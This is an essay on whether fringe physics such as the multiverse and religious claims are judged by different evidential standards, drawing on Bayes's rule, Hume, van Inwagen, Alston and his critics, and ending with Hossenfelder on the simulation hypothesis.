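# Selective scepticism: can fringe scientific speculation and religious claims be judged by different standards?

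## The question and the tools for answering it

Selective scepticism means doubting one class of claims on grounds that would also count against claims one accepts, if applied evenly. Attitudes to religion and speculative physics are a familiar example. Someone may take seriously the multiverse (many universes or regions, most of which we could never observe) or the simulation hypothesis (that our world is a computation run by beings outside it), yet rule out God and miracles entirely. Someone else may believe in God and miracles but dismiss other universes as a physicists' fantasy. Nobody can directly test for a creator or another universe, so both people need to explain why they treat the two kinds of claim differently.

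Steven Weinberg's *Living in the Multiverse* (2005), the text of a talk the physicist gave in Cambridge, shows both attitudes to some degree. String theory, an unfinished theory of particles and gravity, seems to allow an enormous number of possible universes with different physical constants. Weinberg thought this might explain fine-tuning, the apparent fact that life could not exist if certain constants had been slightly different, without a benevolent creator to set them. He compared this to Darwin and Wallace's explanation of the adaptations of living things. He then quoted Christoph Schönborn, the Cardinal Archbishop of Vienna, who had written in the *New York Times* that design in nature is real and that the multiverse was "invented to avoid the overwhelming evidence for purpose and design". Weinberg answered that religious preconceptions cannot decide issues in science. He is only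 a partial example, since he did not argue in the talk that God does not exist, but he recommended an open mind about the multiverse without recommending one about a creator.

A person can also be open to both multiverse theories and religious claims. In *Does God So Love the Multiverse?* (2008), the physicist Don Page, a Christian, disagreed with Schönborn and argued that physicists had proposed different multiverse theories for different reasons, some of them good.

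A pseudonymous neuroscience blogger at Discover gave a sensible account of what is wrong with selective scepticism. A selective sceptic may be quite right about any single claim, because only the evidence about that claim matters. A creationist, for example, might find a real hole in some evolutionary argument. But someone who examines many claims and looks for flaws only in one side's arguments ends up as a partisan for the other side, perhaps without meaning to. So showing that a person is a selective sceptic proves nothing about whether God or other universes exist. Nor do unequal verdicts prove that someone is a selective sceptic, since they may have looked equally hard at both claims and found one better supported.

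The claims being compared differ in kind. Other universes and a simulated world are theoretical proposals, which people reach by extending a theory or an argument. A creator and a miracle are supernatural claims. Philosophers define "supernatural" in different ways, but roughly it covers minds or powers that natural laws do not govern. Theism, the claim that a God exists who made the world, involves much less than any actual religion, which adds claims about particular events. Those events may have dates and witnesses, whereas nobody offers witnesses for the multiverse.

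### What people mean by a "standard"

Complaints about double standards run together at least three things.

An evidential rule is the method by which a person turns evidence into confidence. A well-known one is to proportion belief to the evidence, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemology of Religion* calls evidentialism. If a forecaster's records show that 85% of wet winters were followed by hot summers, she may expect a hot summer after a wet winter, but not with full confidence. Two people can differ over the rule itself. Some philosophers who follow Wittgenstein hold that religious life has its own criteria of justification, and that anyone who judges religious utterances by scientific criteria has misunderstood them.

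Another is the evidential demand, which is how much evidence a claim needs before a person should believe it. A colleague who says he came to work by bus doesn't need to show his ticket. If he says he came by hot-air balloon, people will want to see a photograph. They reason the same way in both cases but ask for more evidence in the second.

The last is the kind of assent in question. People entertain ideas, work on them, believe them and live by them, and grounds that are good enough for one of these may be far from enough for another. A physicist can reasonably spend ten years on a theory that she thinks will probably fail. The encyclopedia cites John Schellenberg, who argues that neither belief nor faith in a personal God is justified, but that a religious attitude of faith in something ultimate is. In the opening cases, a person who entertains the multiverse and declines to *believe*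 in God has not yet treated them differently. One would have to ask whether he is also willing to entertain the idea of God, or whether he in fact believes in the multiverse.

The Christian philosopher Peter van Inwagen gave the dispute a useful formulation in *Is It Wrong Everywhere, Always, and for Anyone to Believe Anything on Insufficient Evidence?* He described a view that he thinks many critics of religion presuppose without arguing for it, and called it the Difference Thesis. On this view, either religious beliefs should meet a stricter epistemic standard than certain other beliefs, such as philosophical and political ones, or the standard is the same and religious beliefs typically do worse under it. Van Inwagen deliberately included both alternatives because he suspected that some critics had the first in mind and others the second, and that they mostly relied on the thesis without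 stating it.

The two halves need different defences. Anyone who holds religion to a stricter standard has to explain why it deserves its own rule, or an extra requirement that other subjects don't face. If the claim is instead that religion does worse under a common standard, its defender has to go through the evidence and show that the case for God does badly. An argument that refutes one half may not affect the other. Van Inwagen compared religion with philosophy and politics, and replacing these with speculative physics changes the problem, since physicists might say that they only work on such theories and do not believe them. He anticipated that reply and was not much impressed by it. A quantum-gravity theorist had told him, without hedging, that superstring theory would come to nothing, while other leading physicists were just as sure of the opposite. Physicists do hold firm beliefs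 about the theory's prospects, whatever they think of its content.

### Bayes's rule

The stricter-standard half gets much of its appeal from the fact that people plainly do ask for more evidence for some claims than for others. Bayes's rule, which bears the name of the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, shows how that can happen with no change of rule at all. In terms of odds it is one multiplication:

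odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × Bayes factor

The odds before the evidence express a claim's prior probability, which is the confidence the claim deserves before one counts that evidence. The Bayes factor is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

A claim with a prior probability of 1 in 100 has odds of 1 to 99, so evidence with a Bayes factor of 99 makes it as likely true as false. A claim with a prior of 1 in a million has odds of 1 to 999,999 and needs a Bayes factor of 999,999 to reach the same point. Reaching 99% confidence takes a further factor of 99 in each case, so the total Bayes factor required is 9,801 for the first claim and almost 99 million for the second.

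These numbers are less daunting than they look, because the strengths of independent pieces of evidence multiply. If each result is twenty times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false, two results give a factor of 400, enough to make the 1-in-100 claim more likely true than false. The one-in-a-million claim needs five, which give a factor of 3.2 million. But the results must be independent, because five experiments with the same hidden flaw provide little more evidence than one.

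The same rule for weighing evidence can lead us to believe a witness in one case and doubt him in another. An urn holds 100 balls, one white and the rest black. Somebody draws a ball, and a witness who gets colours right 999 times in 1,000 reports that it was white. The report is 999 times likelier if the ball was white than if it was black, so the odds of 1 to 99 that it was white become about 10 to 1, and we should believe him. If the urn instead holds a million balls, only one of them white, the same report brings the odds to just 1 to 1,001, and he is almost certainly mistaken.

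If a person who gives God no chance means a prior of exactly zero, no evidence can ever raise it, because zero times any Bayes factor is still zero. Even a prior as harsh as one in a billion could be overturned by enough evidence. Setting the prior at zero is a refusal to consider the evidence, whether a sceptic does it with God or a believer does it with other universes.

Psychologists have measured demands of this sort. In *Religious People Endorse Different Standards of Evidence*, McPhetres and Zuckerman told 702 participants, over three studies, about effects credited either to scientific methods or to God, and asked how many more times the effect would have to recur before they could be certain. Religious participants asked for fewer repetitions than nonreligious ones when the credit went to prayer. Lobato and colleagues repeated the work in *Religiosity Predicts Evidentiary Standards*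 and again found that religious people favoured religious claims over scientific ones, while nonreligious people asked for about the same in both domains. Under Bayes's rule, someone who already thinks that prayer heals should need fewer repetitions, and a nonbeliever who thinks prayer much less likely to work than a drug should ask for more repetitions for prayer than for the drug. Equal demands are therefore not by themselves a sign of even-handedness, and the results don't show that believers are biased and nonbelievers fair. The studies measured how many repetitions people asked for, but not which rule they used to decide. In PsyPost's *Religious people show a general tendency towards credulity compared to nonreligious people*, Lobato added that the claims were fictitious and that the team had tested only one sort of evidence, replications.

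So one rule can lead to unequal demands, and the argument then moves to where the priors come from, which the rule does not specify. Laplace, in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation 1902), explained Bayes's rule in words, saying that the probability of a cause depends on how strongly it would lead to the event, weighted by how likely the cause was to begin with. He also admitted that choosing these priors is "one of the most delicate points of the theory of chance". Physicists with much the same evidence start with, or reach, very different degrees of confidence. Weinberg recalled that Martin Rees would bet his dog's life on the multiverse and Andrei Linde would bet his own life, and said that he himself had just enough confidence to bet the lives of Linde and of Rees's dog.

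This gives a way to detect selective scepticism in Bayesian arguments. If someone assigns God a very low prior, we can ask for the reason and apply it to speculative scientific claims too. The objection that nobody has ever observed God also counts against other universes. The objection that God would be an enormous addition to what we think exists may count against other universes even more, though people disagree about how to measure such additions. A reason that still counts more heavily against God when applied to both is a respectable ground for unequal priors.

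### Three meanings of "untestable"

The commonest reason people give for dismissing either sort of claim is that nobody can test it. The word covers three situations.

Some claims cannot be tested yet. In 2005 Weinberg discussed a proposal about undiscovered particles, but physicists could not test its predictions until the Large Hadron Collider began operating. Few people would call that delay a defect in the proposal.

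Other claims are untestable in principle, meaning that no observation, with any instrument, could distinguish them from their rivals. Every possible observation then has a Bayes factor of 1, so confidence in the claim stays at its prior. This does not make the claim false, or even improbable. An untestable claim is easy to confuse with a claim about something unobservable, which can still be part of a testable theory. Weinberg accepted that we will never observe any universe but our own, and replied that a theory may contain unobservable things as long as enough of the rest of it can be tested.

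Some claims fit any observation because their holders adjust them after the fact. The epidemiologist Adam Kucharski, in *Selective scepticism*, describes how Francis Galton tested in 1872 whether prayer works. Nations pray for their monarchs to live long, so Galton compared ages at death and found that sovereigns lived shorter lives than other wealthy people. He also saw that a defender could say royal life is naturally even deadlier and the prayers partly make up for it. With enough such adjustments, no data on ages at death could count against prayer. Sceptics sometimes do something similar. The sociologist Marcello Truzzi, in *On the Extraordinary*, observed that critics of telepathy experiments sometimes presume fraud without evidence, and nothing an honest experimenter reports could refute that presumption.

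A flexible claim loses ground to a more specific rival when the rival's prediction comes true. If a claim allows a thousand outcomes equally and its rival allows only one of them, and that one occurs, then the outcome was a thousand times more probable under the rival. A claim too vague to give any outcome a particular probability avoids this disadvantage, but no outcome can support it either.

"Supernatural" does not match any of the three senses of "untestable". Galton ran a crude test of a supernatural claim, and Fishman (2007), in *Can Science Test Supernatural Worldviews*, argues that science can assess such claims in general. We can test the claim that a god lengthens the lives of kings, but the claim that a god made the world may be untestable in principle if rival accounts would lead us to expect the same evidence. Multiverse proposals vary in the same way, so anyone who objects to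 either kind of claim by saying "you can't test it" still has to say which sense they mean.

### Extraordinary claims

People discussing this question usually cite the slogan "Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence" and credit it to the astronomer Carl Sagan. The quotation researcher Garson O'Toole (2021), in *Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence*, dates Sagan's wording to 1977 and Truzzi's version, which has "proof" instead of "evidence", to 1975. He also found Benjamin Bayly asking for "a very extraordinary proof" of extraordinary matters in 1708. The geologist David Deming (2016), in *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?*, traces the idea to seventeenth- and eighteenth-century disputes over miracles, above all to David Hume's essay on the subject. The Anglican writer Arthur Ashley Sykes, who defended the Bible's miracles, also accepted the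 maxim in 1740 and held that they met it because biblical prophecies had come true.

The physician David Weinberg (2024) points out in *Do extraordinary claims really require extraordinary evidence?* that whether the maxim is any good depends on what "extraordinary" means. It shouldn't mean strange-sounding. IAI's *Carl Sagan was wrong* gives the example that every breath you take contains about one molecule from Caesar's last breath, which sounds absurd but can be established with ordinary chemistry and arithmetic.

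"Extraordinary" cannot simply mean improbable either. Laplace noticed that drawing the one white ball from a million strikes us as extraordinary, while drawing number 475,813 from a million numbered balls does not, though the chances are identical. Suppose a witness is right 999 times in 1,000. If he misreads a number, he could name any of 999,999 wrong ones, so he would hardly ever name 475,813 by mistake. His report of that number is therefore very strong evidence, and the odds that he is right are 999 to 1. With the white ball, every mistake about a black ball produces the same report, "white", so that report is much weaker evidence. This fits Laplace's explanation of why extraordinary claims need stronger evidence. Witnesses may deceive or be deceived, and the less likely the event, the more likely it is that one of those things has happened.

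In Bayesian terms, an extraordinary claim is one with a very low prior, given everything else we know, and extraordinary evidence is evidence with a very large Bayes factor. Deming agrees that extraordinary evidence is not a special kind of evidence, but he reserves "extraordinary" for claims that a mass of observations directly contradicts. By his definition, a first report of cold fusion would not be extraordinary if nobody had tried that precise apparatus before. This seems too narrow, because what physicists know about nuclei is relevant to the new apparatus even if no one has ever switched it on. But Deming's worry about abuse of the term is fair, because people do call a claim extraordinary when they only mean that most experts reject it.

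Truzzi wanted scientists to judge how extraordinary a claim is by how much it conflicts with existing theory, and he thought they did this badly. Many of them found telepathy easier to believe than Bigfoot, although telepathy would overturn much of psychology and an undiscovered ape would hardly affect zoology. One prominent critic of the paranormal told him that the correlations Michel Gauquelin reported between births and the positions of planets were less likely than the claims of parapsychology. Gauquelin had proposed no cause, and the correlations contradicted no important theory in astronomy or biology. As far as Truzzi could tell, the critic judged them less likely because they reminded him of astrology.

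## The charge that religion is held to a stricter rule

Some defenders of religion say that sceptics weigh evidence in the ordinary way in physics, history and politics but apply a much harsher method to claims about God. This is a more serious accusation than saying that sceptics ask for a lot of evidence, since Bayes's rule already justifies asking for more when a claim starts out less probable. If the accusation is right, sceptics' low opinion of theology comes from their method and not from any fault in theology.

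### Cleanthes and Philo

The classic version of this charge appears in David Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion*, published in 1779, three years after his death. Three friends discuss what people can know about God. Cleanthes thinks we can infer a designer from the order in nature, much as we infer a builder from a house. Demea, rigidly orthodox, thinks God's nature is beyond human understanding. Philo, a sceptic, seems to take Demea's side in Part 1. He says we can't even explain how the parts of a stone hold together, so we shouldn't claim to know how worlds began.

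Cleanthes first replies that nobody lives by such doubts, and says they will see whether Philo leaves by the door or the window when the company breaks up. Philo admits that a sceptic has to act like everyone else, but then makes a better case. He trusts careful reasoning about trade, morals or politics because there we can appeal to common sense and experience at every step, which we can't do in theology. When we reason about the creation of the universe or an infinite mind, he says, we are like foreigners in a strange country who may break its laws at any moment without knowing it. Philo thinks there are always good arguments for distrusting reason, but that in daily life the evidence of the senses outweighs them. Where we have no such evidence, he thinks nothing outweighs those arguments and we should suspend judgement.

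Cleanthes answers that science went beyond common life long ago. Newton explained the rainbow by a minute analysis of rays of light. Copernicus and Galileo argued that the earth moves, which seems to contradict our senses. Anyone who found no fault in their arguments but rejected them because the subject was too remote for human reason would look ridiculous. Remoteness is also a poor guide to what we can know, since astronomers of Hume's time understood the solar system while nobody understood how food nourishes the body. Sceptics accept all this, and in every other science they weigh each piece of evidence and believe in proportion to it. But in theology they reject the conclusions on a general suspicion of human reason, without looking at the evidence. Cleanthes calls this "a plain proof of prejudice and passion". He also describes people with the opposite inconsistency, who firmly believe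 in witches but won't attend to the simplest proposition of Euclid.

Cleanthes is right that if the weakness of human reason is enough to dismiss theology, it is also enough to dismiss astronomy. But Philo's point about experience can be read more narrowly. Anyone with a prism can compare Newton's account of light with what they see, and astronomers could compare Copernicus's system with the observed positions of the planets. If Philo is asking that theology be checked against experience in the same way, he is applying the same rule to both.

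In Part 2 he gives the detailed discussion that Cleanthes had asked for. He argues that the less alike two cases are, the weaker the inference from one to the other. Once we know that blood circulates in some people, we are sure that it circulates in others, and if we have seen it in frogs and fish, we are fairly sure about other animals. People who went on to infer that sap circulates in plants turned out to be wrong. We know that houses have builders because we have seen builders at work, but nobody has watched the making of a universe, and a universe isn't much like a house. This objection also counts against a physicist who reasons confidently about how universes in general begin, so a sceptic who uses it against God must apply it to cosmology too.

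Nobody in the *Dialogues* is entirely consistent on this subject. Philo remarks that theologians disparaged human reason as long as education kept people religious, and praised it once they needed it to defend their doctrines. Cleanthes sees nothing wrong with that, and adds that if some principles tend to confirm true religion, we could have no stronger reason to presume that they are true. This is inconsistent with the standard he had just urged on the sceptics.

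### Clifford's principle

In a 1993 lecture, van Inwagen gave the charge a more exact form. He discussed the Victorian mathematician W. K. Clifford, who argued in *The Ethics of Belief* that it is always wrong, for anyone, to believe anything on insufficient evidence. Clifford's examples were not religious: a shipowner who dishonestly forms a belief about his ship, and agitators who accuse people without checking the public record. Yet almost every anthology on the philosophy of religion reprinted *The Ethics of Belief*, while van Inwagen knew of no anthology on the theory of knowledge that did (one came out shortly after he wrote). He challenged anyone to find a follower of Clifford who had used the principle against something other than religion. Many philosophers think that Marx and Freud produced nonsense, but he had never seen one accuse either man of violating the ethics of belief.

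Van Inwagen thought people didn't apply the principle generally because it would condemn nearly everybody. He believed that we cannot have free will if the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. David Lewis, whom he considered a philosopher of formidable ability, disagreed, although Lewis understood every argument van Inwagen could offer. If those arguments were sufficient evidence, why hadn't they convinced Lewis? The same question arises for anyone with a firm opinion on whether capital punishment deters murder. It arises even in science, where, according to a book van Inwagen quotes, the two leading sides in a dispute about the Neanderthals built convincing but completely different histories from the same fossils.

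His argument goes roughly like this:

1. A critic says that religious beliefs break Clifford's principle, because believers don't have sufficient evidence for them.
2. Evidence is either public, like photographs, measurements and published arguments, or it can also include something that a person can't pass on to others, which van Inwagen calls insight.
3. Suppose that it is public. If there were sufficient public evidence for a belief, most able and careful people who studied it would come to agree.
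4. Able and careful people study the same public evidence and go on disagreeing about philosophy and politics. So most philosophical and political beliefs break the principle too.
5. Suppose instead that evidence can include insight. Then van Inwagen may be justified in disagreeing with Lewis, but the critic can't be confident that no religious believer has a similar insight.
6. Either way, the critic can't use the principle to condemn religion in general while sparing philosophy and politics.

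Step 3 looks weakest to me if "agree" means full agreement. Evidence can make a claim 80% likely and still leave many clever people unpersuaded, and some people who study good evidence misjudge it. A person who holds her philosophical opinions with only moderate confidence can also escape step 4, because she believes no more than the evidence supports. But van Inwagen said he was confident that his own opinions were right, and many people who argue about politics would say the same.

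He offers the appeal to insight only as his best guess, but it could also be used to defend beliefs he rejects. He considers belief in astrology indefensible, yet an astrologer can claim an incommunicable insight as easily as a philosopher can. He might reply that no well-informed people with high intellectual standards defend astrology. In that case, public standing rather than insight distinguishes the philosopher from the astrologer.

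Van Inwagen's argument does not affect critics who say that the evidence counts *against* God, for instance because of all the suffering in the world. He says that this is a different complaint and advises them to make it without appealing to Clifford.

Someone who has held religion to a stricter rule can become consistent either by relaxing that rule or by applying it to everything else. Van Inwagen argues that applying it to everything would require people to become agnostics about most philosophical and political questions, and he knew of no philosopher who lived like that. Nor could philosophers excuse their opinions as harmless, since what people believed about the theories of Locke and Marx changed history. Relaxing the rule would let people firmly hold beliefs that equally able people reject, even on grounds they can't explain. We would then have very little basis for objecting to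 the beliefs of any sect.

The choice depends partly on how disagreement should affect our confidence. Philosophers call two people epistemic peers if they know the evidence equally well and are equally good at judging it. Some hold that you should suspend judgement when you learn that a peer disagrees with you, and others that you may sometimes keep your view. King, in *Religious Skepticism and Higher-Order Evidence*, argues that people who disagree about religion are seldom peers. He imagines James, training to be a Catholic priest, and Ashoka, training to be a Buddhist one. They have explained all their arguments to each other, but each has his own religious experiences and has learned from different teachers. They therefore don't have the same evidence, and neither has much reason to think the other is exactly as reliable as he is.

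This protects believers from one sceptical argument, but King thinks a more dangerous one remains. People can have several kinds of evidence that their judgement on a subject is unreliable, and even if each calls for only a small loss of confidence, the losses add up. That suggests a stricter standard that stops well short of agnosticism about everything. We could lower our confidence wherever such evidence accumulates, whether the subject is God, capital punishment or superstrings. Confidence might fall further on some subjects than on others, but the rule would be the same for all.

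### Alston on perceiving God

Many believers would say that van Inwagen's comparison with philosophy misses the point, because they did not come to believe in God through argument. Alston and Fales's *Does Religious Experience Justify Religious Belief?* mentions a case collected by William James, in which a Swiss man reported feeling God's goodness and power go right through him and then feeling God reply to his prayer. William Alston (1986) claimed in *Perceiving God* that such an experience justifies a belief about what God is doing in much the same way that seeing a lake justifies the belief that there is a lake. The justification holds unless the person has good reason to think that the belief is false or that experiences of this kind are misleading in the circumstances.

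Alston thought that most objections to his view rested on demands that nobody makes of the senses. Some critics want independent proof that God exists and can appear to people before they will take any report of experiencing God seriously. Alston replied that we have no such proof for eyesight. We know about light, eyes and the conditions for seeing accurately only because people have looked at things.

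Another critic might say that we know the senses are reliable because our experience changes when the objects in front of us change, whereas nobody has shown anything similar for God. But we discovered this by using our senses. Alston called this "epistemic circularity", meaning that an argument for a source's reliability takes some of its premises from that same source. In his later example, we learn that milk keeps longer when it is cold, predict that the bottle in the refrigerator will outlast the one on the table, and turn out to be right. But we find out that we were right by looking at the milk or tasting it. Religious experience can support itself in the same way, because people claim to have learned from God that he will let them experience him from time to time. So whether or not circular support counts, it gives the senses no advantage over religious experience.

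Alston is right that neither sense perception nor religious experience can be shown to be reliable without relying on the source itself, but the circular support for sense perception is better. The prediction about the milk could have failed, and we would have perceived the failure, as we often do. Someone who learns from religious experience that God sometimes grants religious experiences has made no prediction that could easily fail. We seem to have better reason to trust a source that risks contradicting itself and mostly doesn't than one that runs little such risk.

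A further objection is that psychology or neuroscience can explain religious experiences without God, while nobody can explain seeing a tree without mentioning the tree. Alston answered that critics reach this conclusion only by leaving out everything people claim to have learned through religious experience, including that God is involved in whatever happens. He also pointed out that even a complete explanation in terms of the brain would not exclude God, since brain events are also the immediate cause of seeing a tree, and the tree is an earlier cause. This shows that God could be among the causes of religious experience, but it is not a reason to think that he is.

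Alston accepted that sense perception and religious experience differ. Everyone uses their senses all day and gets a great deal of detail from them, while religious experience is rare, patchy and obscure. He denied that this makes it less reliable. He argued that we learn much less from smell than from sight but still learn something, and that the kind of insight that led Einstein to relativity is also rare. The Einstein example doesn't help him much, though, because physicists accept relativity on the strength of the tests it has passed and would not accept it on Einstein's insight alone.

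If I say I have found a morel at a certain spot in the forest, and several competent people look there at the time and find nothing, I was wrong. The objection is that no such test exists for the presence of God. Alston replied that Christians do check reports of religious experience, by comparing them with doctrine, with accounts of earlier experiences, and with the effects on the person's life. Unlike the check on the morel, which depends on what other people see, these checks depend on other religious beliefs. He agreed that the tests for morels are much more decisive, but said this is because physical objects behave so regularly that we can say who should see what, and when, whereas the God of Christian belief would not give us that much control over him.

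Someone who marks down religious experience for lacking such regularities is therefore judging one way of forming beliefs by the standards of a more familiar one. Alston called this "epistemic chauvinism" and distinguished it from a double standard. The critic may well apply one standard to everything, but Alston objected that it is the wrong standard for religious experience.

The problem is that almost anyone can use this defence. A telepath can say that his powers fade in front of sceptics. A physicist can say that, if there are other universes, we shouldn't expect to see them. Anyone who accepts "you wouldn't expect a test" on behalf of God has to accept it in these cases too, and the theist, the telepath and the physicist have not yet given a positive reason for belief.

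### Three critics of Alston

Evan Fales, Alston's opponent in their published debate, argues that the demand for checks comes from reasoning about causes, not from the senses. In his example, a skinned cat on a lawn could have been skinned in several ways, so an investigator looks for a bloody knife, fingerprints or witnesses to narrow down the possibilities. Perceiving something likewise means having an experience that it helped to cause, and since other things could have caused the experience, we need some way to rule them out. Fales calls this cross-checking. He thinks we do it so automatically that we seldom notice, and that even bodiless minds trying to perceive angels would have to do it. He is also willing to set aside radical doubts about knowledge for both sides, and to let the mystic use the same principles of reasoning from effects to causes as everyone else.

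He then argued that religious experience does badly. The anthropologist I. M. Lewis had found, in many unrelated religions, that people who make their mystical experiences public tend to use them either to win justice for a marginal group or to support their own claim to leadership. Other researchers had connected such experiences with tiny seizures in the temporal lobes of the brain. The tests mystics apply don't rule out causes like these. An experience with a purely natural cause could pass all the tests used by Teresa of Avila, the sixteenth-century Spanish mystic, who looked for inner peace and good conduct, a vivid memory of the experience, agreement with scripture, and her confessor's approval.

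Prophecy could provide a much better test. Suppose a mystic makes a specific prediction of an unlikely event that neither he nor his followers can bring about, and independent evidence shows that the prediction came first and that the event happened. A message from some exceptionally well-informed being would then be a serious explanation. Fales knew of no recorded Jewish or Christian prophecy that clearly met these conditions, and he cited one in Matthew's Gospel that he thought was plainly false.

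Alston replied that Fales was using a double standard himself. Fales lets people check one sense experience against others, but accuses mystics of begging the question when they check one religious experience against others. Alston also doubted the natural explanations, because Lewis had concentrated on possession cults and many people who report an awareness of God are not in a trance. These doubts are reasonable, but the accusation of a double standard seems weaker, because prophecy lets us test a religious source with the senses, which Alston trusts as much as Fales does. Fales compared Alston to a court that lowers the standard of proof because a crime is hard to prove, and said the sensible thing is to admit that we don't know.

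Richard Gale doubted that mystical experiences are perceptions at all. In *Why Alston's Mystical Doxastic Practice Is Subjective* (1994), he pointed out that Alston counts an experience as perceptual if something seems to present itself to the person, which would include after-images and pains. When two people see a tree, its position makes it one tree that they both see and not two similar trees. Gale thought that a perceived object and its perceivers must all have a place in some shared dimension. He did not require that dimension to be space, because that would unfairly favour the senses. He argued that God has no such place, so nothing could settle whether two mystics had met the same being or two similar ones.

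Gale also answered the defence that God would not submit to tests. Explaining why an experience fails a requirement, he said, does not help it meet the requirement. Alston could reply that the requirement is modelled too closely on the senses, but the more he stresses how different religious experience is, the less he can complain that critics treat it differently from sense experience. In his 1991 book, which has the same title as the paper, he conceded that the Christian way of forming beliefs from experience is inferior to sense perception, though not by enough to leave the beliefs unjustified. When Gale pressed him on how much would be enough, Alston replied in *Response to Critics* (1994) that nobody can put a figure on it, just as nobody can say precisely how far the senses fall short of perfection.

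Showing that critics hold religion to a stricter rule would not by itself show that religious experience is reliable. In *Perceiving God*, Alston argued that it is sensible to go on using a socially established way of forming beliefs, and that anyone who grants this is committed to regarding that way of forming beliefs as reliable. Turri (2008), in *Practical and Epistemic Justification in Alston's Perceiving God*, objected that people can have excellent reasons to keep up a practice that are unrelated to its truth. A religion that promises eternal life may make people who are afraid of death much happier. Nineteenth-century slaveholders went on believing that black people were naturally fit for slavery partly because they profited from it. An outsider could agree that a Christian is sensible to trust her experiences and still have no reason to think they are accurate.

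### The conflict between religions

In his 1986 paper, Alston could only touch on what he said was by far the most serious difficulty, that people in different religions base incompatible beliefs on the same sort of experience. In *Religious Diversity and Perceptual Knowledge of God* he asked why, as a Christian, he should suppose that he is right and that Muslims, Hindus and Buddhists are wrong, when they seem to have the same general kinds of grounds. Critics can press this objection without a double standard, because we would also doubt eyesight if people from different countries looked out of the same window and described different landscapes.

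Alston's first answer was that the conflict shows that the beliefs can't all be true, but not that they can't all be provisionally justified. Witnesses to a road accident may each be justified in trusting their own eyes until they compare notes. In the book he went further and considered what he called the worst case, in which there is no independent reason to prefer any religion to the others. Dastmalchian (2017), in *Lessons for Religious Dialogue from a Philosophical Disagreement*, sets out the comparisons Alston used. We know how to settle the disagreement about the accident, since we can ask which witnesses were inattentive or upset. Psychoanalysts and behaviourists have no agreed way of settling their disputes about neurosis, and Alston thought it reasonable for the analysts to carry on. He also imagined peoples whose senses showed them the world quite differently, some seeing separate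 objects and others a single continuous medium, and held that each should keep relying on its own way of perceiving. He explained to his critics that if there is a neutral way to settle a dispute, it is reasonable to suspend judgement until someone has used it, but that otherwise there is nothing to wait for. He admitted that the diversity of religions weakens the case for each of them, but not so much that belief becomes irrational.

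Suppose the worst case, in which ten religions, taken as whole systems, contradict one another and nothing favours any of them. They then deserve equal probabilities, and since at most one can be true, none can have a probability above 1 in 10. Even if there are only two, neither can be more likely true than false. The lack of a neutral way to settle the dispute doesn't change this, because it is no reason to think one's own side is right.

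Alston would say that nobody is in the position of this impartial observer. A Christian has her own experiences and a Buddhist has his, and people with different evidence can be justified in holding incompatible beliefs. That is true as long as they don't know about each other, but once the Christian learns that Buddhists have experiences that convince them just as thoroughly, that fact is part of her evidence too.

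The calculation applies to complete systems of doctrine and has little bearing on whatever the religions have in common, such as the idea that there is some supreme reality. The philosopher John Hick, whose view Philip Quinn discusses in *Epistemological Problems of Religious Pluralism*, proposed reinterpreting traditional religious claims so that they no longer conflict. Most believers would probably feel they had lost a good deal through this reinterpretation.

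Terence Penelhum, who commented on Alston's paper when it first appeared, agreed that critics of religious experience had used a double standard, and said that he used to be one of them. But he objected that if Alston is entitled to equal treatment for Christianity, so are the other religions, and so are Marxism, Freudianism and many kinds of secular humanism, which have their own supposed insights.

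In *Religious Experience and Religious Diversity* (1994), Schellenberg argued that Alston had overlooked an option. Someone who can't show that her religion is more likely to be true than its rivals can accept it without believing it. She acts on the assumption that it is true and sees what results, as scientists often do with a hypothesis. Dastmalchian thinks their views are closer than they seem, because Alston allows that religious faith can be firmer than the evidence strictly warrants. Schellenberg's proposal would at least put the religious person in the same position as a physicist who works on a theory she does not believe, so neither could accuse the other of having lower standards.

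If disagreement counts against religions, it also counts against a critic's own philosophy and politics, as van Inwagen would insist, and against whichever theory of unobservable universes she prefers.

### Isolated demands for rigour

In *Beware Isolated Demands For Rigor* (2014), the blogger Scott Alexander suggests a general way to tell whether a charge like Cleanthes's is fair, which is to check whether the accused applies the strict standard consistently. The philosopher Heraclitus is supposed to have said that you cannot step into the same river twice, because it is always changing. Alexander imagines him as a cattle rustler who tells the ranchers that a cow changes all the time, so the cow he took is not the one they bought. Yet he expects his banker to recognise him as the same man who deposited his money. If Heraclitus applied his philosophy to everyone, nobody could own anything,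 and he might be a sort of holy madman. Alexander considers him a thief because he applies it only to other people's cows.

Alexander's other example is closer to ordinary scientific argument. A "Science Czar" is shown a study which finds that minimum wages help the economy, and he says that the statistical threshold was too lenient. When the economists meet a stricter one, he objects that the study was only correlational. When they run a randomised trial on whole countries, he worries about unpublished results. Each objection is sensible. Then a survey of six restaurants in Ohio finds a non-significant trend the other way, and he declares the question closed. Alexander does not object to people who are this demanding about everything, but he would ask the Czar whether he is willing to demand as much of results he likes.

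This question helps clarify several of the disputes above. A philosopher who uses Clifford's principle against the Church makes an isolated demand for rigour if she is certain of her own views on free will, but not if she is equally tentative about God, free will and tax policy. Insisting on non-circular proof that religious experience is reliable, while trusting one's eyes without such proof, is also an isolated demand. Fales's demand for cross-checking is not, because he applies it to cats, electrons and angels alike. Believers can make isolated demands too. Alexander suggests applying a Bayesian argument for the truth of the Gospels to Mormonism, to see whether it works equally well there.

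The Czar could still justify his higher demands with strong earlier evidence that minimum wages do harm. If he has none, he is being unfair, but that doesn't make the studies he rejected any stronger, and the first one was still only correlational.

Van Inwagen said that he had not argued that anybody's religious beliefs were justified, and that Clifford's principle might be correct for all he had shown. If it is, a critic who has used it only against religion should also apply it to her own opinions, but the believer is no better off than before.

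## The view that untestable physics deserves the same verdict as religion

Someone who dismisses religion as untestable can avoid a double standard by dismissing untestable physics too, as the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder does. In Nautilus' *Mind the Gap Between Science and Religion* (2019), she distinguished three meanings of the claim that we live in a computer simulation. The first is only that the universe follows equations, which she considered a funny way of talking about the laws of nature. The second is that the universe works like our own computers, processing units of information in separate time steps. Physicists can test this, and she said it has failed so far because it is very hard to derive the known laws of nature from such a process, even approximately. The third is that a superior intelligence programmed our world. Nobody inside the simulation could test that, and Hossenfelder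 called belief in such a programmer "tech-bro monotheism".

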